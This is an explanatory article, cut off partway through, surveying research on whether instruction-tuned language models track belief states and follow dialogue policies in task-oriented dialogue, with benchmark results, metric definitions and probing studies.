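# Whether instruction-tuned language models track belief states and follow dialogue policies without explicit grounding

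## What are belief states, dialogue policies and explicit grounding?

Task-oriented dialogue is conversation meant to complete a specific task, such as booking a hotel or refunding an order, usually through a database or software tools. A reply can be polite, relevant and grammatical but still wrong, because the system searched for the wrong thing or booked too early. For decades, engineers guarded against such errors by building the system from separate parts. One part kept the belief state, a record of what the user currently wanted, and another, the dialogue policy, chose the system's next step. Instruction-tuned language models, which developers have trained further to carry out written requests, can hold the same conversations without either part.

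Whether such models do the work of the missing parts has been an open question since 2023. The survey *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual answer, that the models complete dialogues plausibly but "often fail to track belief states and follow policies without explicit grounding". It credits the finding to Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* The 2023 experiments covered the two alleged failures and the alleged remedy unevenly. Hudeček and Dušek measured state tracking directly but left the policy implicit, so their models had no written rules to follow or break.

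### From a pipeline to a single model

Suppose a user types that they want a four-star hotel in the east of the city. In the classical design, which Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre (2022), in *Do you follow me?*, describe in detail, the system goes through these steps before it answers:

1. A language-understanding component identifies the intent (find a hotel) and picks out the relevant details (four stars, east).
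2. A state tracker merges those details with whatever the user said earlier and so updates the belief state.
3. The system queries its database with the belief state and gets back, say, fifteen hotels.
4. The policy looks at the state and the search result and chooses an action, for instance to ask for a price range.
5. A generator turns the action into a sentence: "I found fifteen. What price range would you like?"

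Many later systems combine the first two steps by reading the details straight from the text. Dividing a system into parts gives engineers control because they can inspect what each part produces. It is also expensive, because training the parts usually requires people to label the correct state and action at every turn of a dialogue.

An instruction-tuned model can replace some or all of this pipeline. Hudeček and Dušek kept its outline and called a general-purpose model three times per turn. The first call identified the domain (such as hotels or trains), the second wrote out the slot values that had changed, and the third wrote the reply from the conversation, the updated state and the database results. Asking a model to write out the state without training it for the task is called prompted state tracking. No step in their system chose an action, so any policy it had was implicit in the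 call that wrote the reply.

The more radical arrangement also drops the written state. The developer gives the model the conversation so far, perhaps with descriptions of the tools it may call, and the model outputs either a reply or a tool call. A search call exposes a few values as its arguments, but otherwise there is no written belief state to check.

### The belief state, and a hotel in the north

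A slot is a field that the task needs, such as the hotel's area, and a value is what the user wants in it, such as north. The belief state at turn *t* is the set of slot-value pairs that hold at that point, which King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, write as

$$b_t = \{(s_1, v_1), (s_2, v_2), \ldots, (s_n, v_n)\}$$

In a system that covers several domains, each slot name includes its domain, so hotel-area and restaurant-area are different slots. A domain's schema lists its slots, permitted values and operations. If a user has no preference about a slot, the state records a special "don't care" value instead of leaving the slot empty. Information the user asks for, such as the hotel's phone number, counts separately as a requested slot.

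The word "belief" comes from an older design, in which the state was a probability distribution over the possible states of the dialogue, especially the user's goal. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) explain in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* that speech recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, so a system did better to assign probabilities to both "east" and "west" than to commit to one.

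Now let the hotel conversation run for three turns, under one rule: the system must confirm the details with the user before it books. (Dates and guests are left out to keep the state short.)

| Turn | What the user asks for | Correct belief state after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a four-star hotel in the east | {stars = 4, area = east} |
| 2 | something cheap | {stars = 4, area = east, price = cheap} |
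| 3 | "make it the north" | {stars = 4, area = north, price = cheap} |

The state only grows at turn 2, but at turn 3 a new value replaces "east", which becomes a superseded value. The user never says to forget the east, and the word stays in the conversation, so a model that answers from the history still receives it as input.

A model could reply to turn 3 with "Good choice! I've found a cheap four-star hotel on the east side with free parking. Shall I book it?" This reply sounds correct and follows the rule, since it names the details and asks before booking. But the search used the old value for the area, so a user who says yes without reading closely gets a hotel in the wrong part of town. The reply "Done! I've booked you a cheap four-star hotel in the north" has the state right but breaks the rule, because the model booked without asking first.

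The cause of the reply about the east is also unclear. The model may never have added the change to north to whatever internal record it keeps. Or it might write out a correct belief state on request and still reply about the east.

Trackers update the state in one of two ways. Some rebuild the whole state from the full conversation at every turn, which can correct earlier errors but can also drop correct values. Others predict only the change (here, area = north) and add it to the previous state, so an error stays until something overwrites it. Hudeček and Dušek chose the second method because their models had trouble listing every active value consistently.

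### Two meanings of "policy" and two of "grounding"

In the pipeline, the policy determines the system's next step. Young and colleagues write it as a decision rule, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, which returns an action given the state at turn *t*. Older commercial systems implemented the rule as a flow chart, and later ones learned it from rewards. "Action policy" is an unambiguous name for it. After turn 1 of the hotel conversation, an action policy might ask about price or list a few hotels straight away. Both are sensible, so an action policy is hard to grade against a recorded dialogue, which shows only the action one clerk happened to take.

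A written policy is a document of rules that the system must obey, such as "confirm the details before booking" or a company's refund terms. Agents in τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which a language model plays the customer, must follow such a document while they serve the customer, so a grader can point to the sentence that the agent broke. Acikgoz and colleagues discuss both senses of "policy" under one heading. The two are easy to confuse, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, because a system may choose good next steps and still skip a mandatory check, or follow every rule and still be tiresome to deal with.

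Explicit grounding means giving the model a belief state, rules or database results in a checkable form, or keeping them in a component outside the model. For example, a developer might paste {stars = 4, area = north, price = cheap} into the prompt before the model writes its reply, or write a program that blocks the booking call until the user has confirmed. The program is the stronger form of grounding, because the model can ignore the pasted state but cannot make the booking call until the program allows it. In experiments, researchers often supply the oracle belief state, which is the correct state copied from the dataset's annotations, to see what a model does when tracking errors are removed.

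Psychologists and linguists use "grounding" differently, to mean establishing that the other person has understood what was said "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", as Clark and Brennan (1991) put it in *Grounding in Communication*. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still uses their account. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found that language-technology researchers use the term for any linking of text to data, and urged them to adopt the richer sense of building shared understanding through clarification and confirmation.

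Conversational grounding is the clearer name for that richer sense. A system that asks "a cheap four-star hotel in the north, is that right?" is doing it, even if it stores no state. Another system could keep a flawless record in a database without ever checking it with the user. The hotel rule connects these notions because it is a written policy that requires conversational grounding, and an explicit belief state would give the system the details to read back.

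### MultiWOZ and SGD

Most work on state tracking uses one or both of two datasets. The older one, *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), contains typed conversations between pairs of crowd workers. One worker played a tourist with a written task, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi and booking it for three people and five nights. The other played a clerk, who searched a database by entering the tourist's requirements in a web form. The contents of the form became the belief-state annotation. The dataset has 10,438 conversations in seven domains, including hotels, trains, police and hospital, and 7,032 of them span more than one domain.

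MultiWOZ includes changes of mind by design. Some task sheets give the tourist an initial request that matches nothing in the database and an alternative to fall back on. The dialogues therefore contain superseded values, but these are fairly easy to track because the clerk signals the change by saying that nothing matches. An unprompted change, such as "make it the north", is probably harder to catch.

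The annotations are also noisy. A 2019 audit found errors in 40% of turns in the original release, and researchers have since published four corrected versions. *A Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Pipeline for Dialogue Understanding* (2024) reports results on version 2.1 because most earlier papers used it and on 2.4 because it is the most stable. Scores on different versions are not directly comparable.

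Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) introduced the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*. Two programs, one playing the user and the other the system, generated an outline of each conversation, which crowd workers then paraphrased into natural English. Annotation errors are rare because the state is generated before the wording. The drawback is that the flow of each conversation comes from a simulator. The training portion has over 16,000 dialogues in 16 domains.

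SGD's main difficulty is its schemas. Each service describes its own slots in plain language, and one may record gender as "male" or "female" while another uses "M" or "F". Many services in the test set never appear in training, and *PyTOD* (2025) reports that 77% of the test dialogues involve an unfamiliar schema. A schema also lists the slots that the system must fill before it may call an operation, so it is a small written policy. In the paper's sample dialogues, the system reads the details back before it reserves a table or a car. *DarwinTOD* (2026) still uses SGD as a benchmark.

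### Three ways to keep score

Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which the entire predicted belief state is right. One wrong, missing or surplus value makes the whole turn count as zero. (Some evaluators forgive small differences in spelling.)

Slot F1 gives partial credit. Precision *P* is the share of predicted slot-value pairs that are correct, recall *R* is the share of correct pairs that the tracker predicted, and

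$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a tracker still has "east" after turn 3, two of its three predicted pairs are right, and it finds two of the three correct pairs. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67, but its joint goal accuracy for the turn is 0. Some papers pool all pairs before computing F1 and others average F1 over slots and turns, so F1 figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

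A third measure, slot accuracy, scores every slot in the schema, including the empty ones, and most authors now distrust it. MultiWOZ evaluations usually count 30 slots, so the tracker stuck on "east" would get 29 of 30, or 97%. In *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022) calculated that a tracker predicting nothing would score about 81% on MultiWOZ 2.1.

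Joint goal accuracy errs in the opposite direction. Suppose a tracker gets each of 30 slots right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98^30, or about 0.55, so the tracker fails nearly half its turns. Real errors cluster, which weakens the effect a little. In *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) measured a slot accuracy of 97.35% and a joint goal accuracy of 52% for one tracker. Independent errors would have given a joint goal accuracy of about 45%.

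Errors also carry forward. If a tracker makes one mistake at turn 2 of a six-turn dialogue and nothing corrects it, turns 2 to 6 all count as wrong and the score is one in six, even if the tracker handles everything new in the last four turns correctly. Dey and colleagues give an example from MultiWOZ in which a mistake at the third of six turns left only the first two correct. Even that mistake was debatable, because the tracker had left out the hotel's area and star rating, which the clerk had mentioned but the user had never asked for.

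This strictness is partly justified, since a hotel with the right price and star rating in the wrong part of town is a wrong booking. But a joint goal accuracy of 50% does not mean that the tracker gets half of what users say wrong. When Dey and colleagues had people rate how well a tracker kept up with the user in 100 conversations, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with joint goal accuracy.

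Task success is the share of dialogues in which the system meets the user's goal, and the criteria differ by benchmark. On MultiWOZ, the system must offer a suitable hotel, restaurant or train and supply every piece of information the user requested. SGD has no goal annotations, so Hudeček and Dušek counted a dialogue there as successful if the system captured all the slots correctly and provided everything requested. Because their SGD success rate includes state tracking, it cannot be separate evidence that good tracking leads to good outcomes. Neither definition checks whether the system followed the right procedure, so a system that booked the cheap four-star hotel in the north without asking the user first would lose no points on either.

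## Can instruction-tuned models report the belief state when asked?

The most direct test of a tracker is to have the model write out the belief state after each turn and compare it with the annotators' labels. Hudeček and Dušek did this in 2023 with models that are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The scores still matter because the claim that language models need explicit grounding goes back to this experiment, and because other researchers have since rerun it with different results.

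### The 2023 experiment

Suppose a user opens with "I want a cheap place to stay". The first of the three calls returns the domain, "hotel". The second, whose prompt describes the hotel slots and the permitted values for most of them, returns a cheap price range. The database has 23 matches, and the third prompt includes that number. The model then replies, using placeholders instead of real names and addresses.

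Hudeček and Dušek tested five models with this procedure. ChatGPT was the only commercial model, and the other four, Alpaca-LoRA, Tk-Instruct, GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML, were open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. They tested each model with two kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained only instructions and a description of the domain. The few-shot prompt added two labelled snippets from similar conversations and a deliberately corrupted copy of each, to show the model what a wrong answer looks like. The snippets came from a store of ten per domain, about 0.6% of the MultiWOZ training data. A larger store did not improve the results further.

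The researchers also ran every combination twice, once with the state that the model had written itself and once with the oracle belief state. These are the scores on MultiWOZ 2.2:

| Model and prompt | Joint goal accuracy | Task success, model's own state | Task success, oracle state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Tk-Instruct, few-shot | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
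| Alpaca-LoRA, few-shot | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| GPT-NeoXT, few-shot | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OPT-IML, few-shot | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Best supervised systems | 0.60 | 0.82 | not tested |

The supervised systems had trained on labelled MultiWOZ dialogues, and even the best prompted model got fewer than half as many states right. On SGD the four open models did worse still. None got more than 6% of states right, and even with the oracle state none succeeded in more than a quarter of dialogues. (Hudeček and Dušek left ChatGPT out of the SGD runs to save money.)

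The oracle column shows how much tracking errors reduce success. With few-shot prompts, giving ChatGPT the correct state raised its success rate by 24 points, which closes a little under two thirds of the gap to the supervised systems. Alpaca-LoRA's success rate rose from almost zero to 41%. So tracking errors caused a good part of the failures. But ChatGPT still failed about a third of dialogues when given the correct state, and those failures must come from the reply.

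The automatic test replays recorded conversations, so the user can't object to a mistake. Hudeček and Dušek therefore also had six annotators talk to ChatGPT and Tk-Instruct, with 25 dialogues for each model. ChatGPT completed 76% of its dialogues and Tk-Instruct 64%. The annotators judged that ChatGPT had captured everything they told it in 88% of cases, and they had to clarify or correct something about once per dialogue. With only 25 dialogues, ChatGPT's true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 89%.

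These live conversations had no annotations to copy from, so the models had to rely on their own states. ChatGPT still did better than in the automatic test with the oracle state (0.68). One likely reason is that people correct the model when, for example, it suggests a hotel in the wrong part of town, which gives it another chance. Another likely reason is that people accept answers that a program comparing text would reject. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

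Hudeček and Dušek then read about 20 failed dialogues per model and sorted the errors into two groups. Some looked fixable with a better prompt or a more tolerant parser, such as a badly formatted state or a value in the user's words instead of the database's. Others looked inherent to the models. The most important of these was that all five models offered places that were not in the database, in 10% to 20% of the failed dialogues (two to four per model). GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML often kept writing after the reply had ended and sometimes made up the user's next turn. Tk-Instruct occasionally copied the belief state from the example in its prompt.

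### What the experiment does and does not support

Acikgoz and colleagues say this study shows that models fail both to track belief states and to follow policies without explicit grounding. The belief-state part of that summary is fair, at least for these five models under a strict metric.

There is much less evidence about whether the models follow dialogue policies. Hudeček and Dušek left the policy implicit and used no score that depended on the order of the system's actions. The closest thing to a policy was a few output instructions, such as to write the state in a set format and to use placeholders for names, and the models sometimes broke them. A model that ignores a formatting instruction might well ignore a refund rule too, but that is a guess, which Hudeček and Dušek did not test.

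The phrase "without explicit grounding" also describes the set-up poorly, because the prompt contained a written state and a database result in every condition. The conditions differed in whether the state was correct, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.68 measures the effect of tracking errors. Measuring the benefit of having a written state at all would have required a third condition, in which the model answered from the conversation alone. The model also invented hotels when the search result was in the prompt, so those failures occurred with grounding.

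Hudeček and Dušek themselves drew a narrower conclusion, that a language model paired with a separate, specially trained tracker could be a workable design.

### Asking in a different way

A prompted tracker's score depends heavily on the prompt. In *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking*, Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT through its public web page in January 2023. They described the slots once, in plain language, at the start of the chat, then pasted in the dialogue one exchange at a time and collected the model's state updates. They gave no examples and never restated the state so far. Joint goal accuracy was 31.5% on the 1,000 test dialogues of MultiWOZ 2.1.

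That is more than twice the 0.13 that Hudeček and Dušek got from ChatGPT, also without examples. The two teams used different versions of ChatGPT, different releases of the dataset and different prompts, and nobody has worked out how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Heck and colleagues considered the result mixed. ChatGPT scored well below supervised trackers, which reached close to 60%, but well above most earlier zero-shot trackers, which had no training on the domain they were tested on. Researchers usually compare zero-shot trackers one domain at a time, which is easier because each turn has fewer slots to get wrong. On that measure, ChatGPT averaged 56.44% over five domains, compared with 48.74% for the best earlier method that did not prompt a large model. *Towards LLM-driven Dialogue State Tracking*, another 2023 paper, also reports ChatGPT well ahead of earlier zero-shot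 trackers, on both MultiWOZ and SGD. Its researchers also tuned an open model specifically for tracking, which came within 2.4 points of ChatGPT on average.

The errors that Heck and colleagues found are more informative than the total:

- When the user stated a value outright, ChatGPT did better than a strong supervised tracker. This is also the most common case.
- When the system proposed a value and the user accepted it ("I'd recommend the Autumn House", "Yes please"), ChatGPT failed to record about 28% of such values.
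- When a slot referred back to something said earlier, ChatGPT noticed the reference in about 65% of cases, and then left 23% of those unresolved. Asked for a taxi between a hotel and a restaurant that the user had already chosen, it recorded the destination as "hotel".
- ChatGPT was good at noticing that a user had no preference, but it also recorded "don't care" for slots that the user had never brought up.

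The taxi error is a real tracking failure because "hotel" does not identify a specific destination. The other errors are more debatable, because the annotators' rules determine whether a system's suggestion belongs in the state, and the prompt did not include those rules.

A year earlier, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking*, had done better with an older model. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code and not tuned to follow instructions, so their result bears on prompting in general more than on instruction tuning. They had Codex write the state as a database query in SQL, the standard query language. Each domain became a table and each slot a column, so the hotel request from the first section would come out roughly as

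`SELECT * FROM hotel WHERE stars = 4 AND area = north AND pricerange = cheap`

The prompt also contained ten labelled examples that resembled the current turn. It gave the previous belief state and the latest exchange instead of the whole conversation so far. With examples drawn from about 80 labelled dialogues, Codex reached a joint goal accuracy of 43% on MultiWOZ 2.1 and 48% on version 2.4. With a single example to show the format, it reached 35.3% on version 2.4.

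Hu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on 100 development dialogues. Their full method scored 58.7%, and the alternatives did worse:

| Change to the method | Joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|
| Slot-value pairs instead of SQL | 49.1% |
| Whole conversation instead of previous state and latest exchange | 52.0% |
| Examples chosen at random | 29.8% |

A written state seems to have helped the model more than the whole conversation did. But Hu and colleagues point out that long conversations did not always fit into the prompt, and cutting them may explain some of the difference.

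The score is even more sensitive to the choice of examples. When the researchers used the correct answers to pick the most helpful examples, which is cheating, it rose to 82.9%. The same weights thus scored anywhere from 30% to 83%. Some of the rise came from examples that nearly gave the answer away, but copying the nearest example's label scored only 24.6%. A low score from one prompt is therefore better read as a lower bound on what the model can report.

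Codex predicted the changes at each turn accurately throughout the dialogue, but the accumulated state got worse as old mistakes piled up. Even the full method, with a slot F1 of 93.3%, reached only 58.7% joint goal accuracy.

### The 2025 rerun

Steindl, Kestler and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved, Strong Baseline for Pre-Trained Large Language Models*, found several programming oversights in the 2023 pipeline. Some prompts contained errors, some lists of permitted slots and values were wrong, and the program picked a domain at random when a model named one that did not exist. They corrected these problems, adjusted how the program read the models' answers, and ran the same three calls with newer open models, again on MultiWOZ 2.2 and with two examples in the prompt.

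An additional step, called Self-Check, prompts the model after each call to check its previous answer against the task and the required format, and to repeat the answer if it was right. This doubles the number of calls.

| Model | Joint goal accuracy, without and with Self-Check | Task success, without and with Self-Check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.17 / 0.41 | 0.17 / 0.48 |
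| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 / 0.50 | 0.04 / 0.46 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.07 / 0.37 | 0.12 / 0.37 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.64 |

Steindl and colleagues conclude that newer models can report the belief state without any training for the task, contrary to the 2023 conclusion. The results mostly support this, with two qualifications.

The improvement came from newer models rather than the corrected code. When Steindl and colleagues reran three of the 2023 models, none got more than 7% of states right, and Tk-Instruct fell from 16% to 4%. Self-Check made the old models worse in nearly every case, because their second answers were mostly unrelated to the task. The Qwen models did well on the first attempt.

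The gap between the models that Steindl and colleagues ran and the trained systems they treat as the state of the art had narrowed but not closed. The trained systems reach 0.64 in joint goal accuracy and 0.84 in task success, against 0.50 and 0.64 for the best of their own models. Their table also lists more elaborate systems built on language models that score higher than their own. CAPID, which was fine-tuned and tested on version 2.1, reaches 0.83 in joint goal accuracy, and InstrucTODS, which relies on prompting, reaches 0.76 in task success. The table also puts ChatGPT at 0.56 in joint goal accuracy, ahead of all their own models, but that figure is Heck and colleagues' average over single domains. The comparable figure is 0.315 (on version 2.1), so progress since 2023 is larger than it appears from their table.

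Llama-3.1-70B, the largest Llama, went from 3% of belief states right to 50% when the program had it check its own work. It would not have gained 47 points that way if it could not track the state. The first score was so low because the tracking prompt suited the model badly, and it mostly returned empty answers. Part of the improvement also came from better domain choices, which matter because the program offers the model only the chosen domain's slots. The model named the right domain 59.8% of the time on its first attempt and 94.6% after checking.

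When a model writes its state on request, joint goal accuracy depends both on whether the model can work out what the user wants and on whether it writes the answer in the form the program expects. The 2023 models were bad at writing in the expected form, and it is hard to say how bad they were at working out what the user wanted.

Steindl and colleagues ran no oracle condition, so their results leave open how much of the remaining shortfall in task success comes from tracking.

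A second pass has also helped in other work. *CorrectionLM* (2024) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned to correct draft states. Its joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ rose by 16.1 points to roughly 56%, higher than the much larger GPT-4o scored in a single attempt.

Scores for the strongest models of 2026 are missing from this literature. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, published a new comparison in May. Their specialised system reached 65.19% on MultiWOZ 2.2, and the best approach that relied on a language model from end to end reached 38.43%. But the language models in their experiments were Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were well behind the frontier by then. Nobody should take 38% as the limit of what a current model could report. (The specialised system itself uses a language model to fill in values, after small trained components have decided which slots the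 user has mentioned.)

### How far to trust the labels

Except on SGD, these scores measure agreement with the noisy MultiWOZ labels. The first corrected release, version 2.1, addressed errors in more than 32% of the state annotations, according to *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026). In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Codex with the whole training set available as examples scored 50.65% on version 2.1 and 62.43% on version 2.4, whose main changes are cleaner validation and test labels. The model and method were the same, so the 12-point difference is mostly due to the labels.

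Besides making careless mistakes, the annotators followed different rules. *DARD* (2024) analyses the tracking errors that Claude 3 Sonnet made on version 2.2. In 54% of them, the model listed everything in the label plus something more, usually a detail that the system had mentioned and the user had not. Only some annotators recorded such details. A tracker cannot determine which kind of annotator labelled a given dialogue, although it can learn the usual practice by training on thousands of the dialogues. A later team changed the labels in over 70% of dialogues to make them consistent.

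This probably hurts prompted models more than trained ones. It would also help explain why well-chosen examples made such a difference to Codex, since the examples show the model how these annotators behaved.

Scores also depend on how the tracker's output is compared with the label. *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4* (2024) gives an example in which a tracker wrote "slug and lettuce" for a restaurant name and the label was "the slug". Exact matching counted this as an error, but human judges counted it as correct. Hudeček and Dušek allowed small differences in spelling, while Steindl and colleagues required an exact match, so the newer models got their better scores under the stricter rule.

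Label errors can also inflate a model's score. In another example from the same paper, the user accepts the system's suggestion of All Saints Church, but the label omits it, so a tracker that also misses it gets full marks.

It helps to sort the errors before counting them. *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) first separates errors in the current turn from errors carried over from earlier turns. Within each group, it separates values the tracker missed from values it should not have written. Values it should not have written include a value that appears nowhere in the dialogue, a wrong value for the right slot, and a wrong change to an earlier entry. If the user in the hotel conversation asks for the north at turn 3 and the tracker keeps "east", that is a current-turn error. If "east" is still there at turn 6, it is the same error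 carried over.

On the other hand, scores could be too high if the models were trained on the test data. MultiWOZ has been free to download since 2018, and Hudeček and Dušek, Heck and colleagues, and Steindl and colleagues all say they cannot rule out that their models had seen it. Steindl and colleagues think it very probable. They also suspect that fine-tuning a language model on the training dialogues makes it easier for the model to reproduce memorised test dialogues, which would inflate the scores of the fine-tuned models they compare against. Acikgoz and colleagues raise the same worry about fixed benchmarks in general.

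Nobody has measured how much leaked test data raises scores on MultiWOZ. Noisy labels and strict matching lower scores, making prompted models look worse than they are, and there is no good way to estimate the net effect. Leakage is a smaller concern for the low scores of 2023, since a model that gets 13% of states right has not gained much from having seen the answers.

### Tests that do not depend on MultiWOZ

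Shim, Seo and colleagues (2025) built *ToolDial*, a dataset of 11,111 dialogues with about nine turns each. They chose the labels for each dialogue first, including the software tools it would need, a sequence of moves, and the values the user would supply. GPT-4o then wrote the conversation to fit. The belief state consists of the tool the system intends to call, the inputs that tool takes, and the values the user has given for them so far. A state counts as correct only if all of it matches, ignoring capitalization and special characters.

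Each model did the task in two settings. In one, the history contained the correct state from every earlier turn. In the other, the history left out those states, so the model had to work from the conversation and its record of tool use.

| Model | Earlier correct states shown | Earlier states removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 77.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8% | 67.7% |
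| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on ToolDial | 92.7% | 72.2% |

A correct record of the earlier states raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 14 points and the small Llama model's by more than twice that. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the record than without it, an odd result that Shim and colleagues do not explain. Without the earlier states, accuracy also fell as dialogues got longer. The fine-tuned model's accuracy held steady in long dialogues only when it was given the correct states.

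GPT-4o may have had an advantage in these results because it wrote the dialogues on which it was tested. Some errors also don't concern what the user wants. For example, the state includes whether the system has settled on a tool, which it must decide from a numerical search score. Without the earlier states, Llama 3 8B made 5,090 errors, of which 1,423 involved a wrong value and 2,663 involved leaving out input fields listed in the tool's documentation. A program could supply those fields automatically.

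When asked to predict the system's next move, the GPT models were right about 60% of the time. They tended to answer when they should have asked for missing details first.

A still simpler approach is to drop the booking agent. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses three small puzzles. In one, three people stand in a line and swap places. In another, they swap the objects in their hands. In the third, switches turn the lights in three rooms on and off. The model reads the starting state and up to ten changes, then answers one question about the final state, such as what person B is holding. Programs generate the puzzles and the answers, so the answers don't depend on annotators' judgement, and a model is unlikely to have memorised a particular puzzle.

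Almost every model answered correctly when there were no changes to follow, so they understood the question. After that they diverged:

- GPT-3.5 and Mixtral were close to guessing after two or three changes in the puzzles about places and objects.
- Llama 3 70B also fell to guessing on those two puzzles when it answered directly. When the prompt told it to reason in writing first, it stayed above 70% on the puzzle about places even after ten changes. On the puzzle about objects it did so for up to eight changes and then dropped to about 60%.
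- GPT-4o scored between 90% and 100% on all three puzzles at every length, with or without that instruction.

These puzzles are harder than hotel booking because the model often has to work out an answer that appears nowhere in the text, whereas a user who says "make it the north" states the new value. But nobody in the puzzles is vague, changes the subject or accepts a suggestion with "sounds good", which makes them easier. GPT-4o's results suggest that when a model of its generation gets a booking wrong, the cause is unlikely to be an inability to apply a handful of updates in order.

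Rezaee and colleagues also measured the length of the answers. GPT-4o's answers grew steadily longer as the number of changes increased, whether or not the prompt told it to show its reasoning (the correlation was 0.85 without the instruction and 0.91 with it). GPT-3.5's answer length had almost no relation to the number of changes. GPT-4o evidently worked through the changes in its written answers even without being told to, so it got its near-perfect scores while writing down the state as it went.

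## How do models hold the state when they never write it down?

A booking agent often has no room to write out each change as GPT-4o did on the puzzles. It goes straight from the conversation to a search call, so any tracking happens in the numbers inside the network. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for the belief state there. (Larry Heck, the second author, is not the Heck who tested ChatGPT in 2023.)

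The study tested eight open, instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. In the main experiments, each model read a MultiWOZ conversation and then an instruction to write the user's current search constraints on one line, such as "domain: hotel; area: north". That line is in effect a small belief state, but the model writes it only when it acts. The experiments examine what the model holds before it starts writing.

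### What a readout can and cannot show

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers, called activations, that its layers revise in turn. When a layer revises the activations at one position, an operation called attention lets it use information from earlier positions but not later ones. So when the user says "make it the north" at turn 3, the activations for "east" in turn 1 don't change.

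A linear readout, or probe, tests whether simple arithmetic can recover a fact from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the activations show that the user has asked for a particular area. They collect the activations $h$ from thousands of dialogues whose annotations give the answer, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score

$$w \cdot h + b$$

comes out high when the user has named an area and low otherwise. They then fix the weights and try them on new dialogues. Simple arithmetic is an advantage here, because a powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself from raw material that the model had never put together.

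A successful readout shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a readout could probably also recover from the activations at "north" that the word has five letters, and no booking depends on that. To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. A failed readout is also inconclusive, because the information may be at another position or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

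### An outline without the values

Dokme and Heck took readings in three places: where the user stated a value, at the last position before the model starts writing its query (the decision site), and just after a slot name they had added to the prompt.

| What the readout had to recover | Where | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| The active domain | Decision site | F1 0.926 to 0.976 |
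| The slots the user has constrained | Decision site | F1 0.752 to 0.808 |
| The information the user has requested | Decision site | F1 0.662 to 0.802 |
| The exact value | Where the user said it | 96.1% to 99.3% correct |
| The exact value | Decision site | 18.2% to 31.3% correct |
| The exact value | Just after the slot name | 61.8% to 94.2% correct |

The figures for exact values all come from the same 3,255 cases, where the user had stated the value exactly three turns before the decision. High accuracy at the mention is expected, because the activations there come from the word itself. The low accuracy at the decision site is more informative. The design of these networks allows a model to gather the current values at that point, yet the readouts recovered little more than an outline of the request.

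For the last row, the researchers appended text such as "domain: hotel; area:" and read the activations at the position from which the model would write the value. Accuracy rose sharply in every model. In the hotel conversation, the activations before the query would show that the user cares about area, stars and price, but "north" would become easy to read only after "area:". Because the researchers supplied the slot name, the result does not show that the model would have written that slot unprompted. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy after the slot name was 82% to 98% for values from a short fixed list but stayed between 3% and 36% for names, times and booking numbers.

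### Hiding and swapping what the user said

If a model retrieves a value from the place where the user said it, blocking attention to that place should make its queries less accurate. Dokme and Heck tested this with values that the user had given at least three turns earlier and that the system had not repeated since. When they blocked every later position from attending to those words, the share of cases in which the models chose the right value fell from between 47% and 61% to between 20% and 24%. Blocking an equally long stretch of text elsewhere changed the result by less than one percentage point.

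With the value blocked, the readouts for domains, slots and requests gave the same answers as before at least 98% of the time. The blocking was crude, since it also disturbed anything the model computes from the words of the value on the way to the query. But it does show that the model had kept no adequate substitute for the mention.

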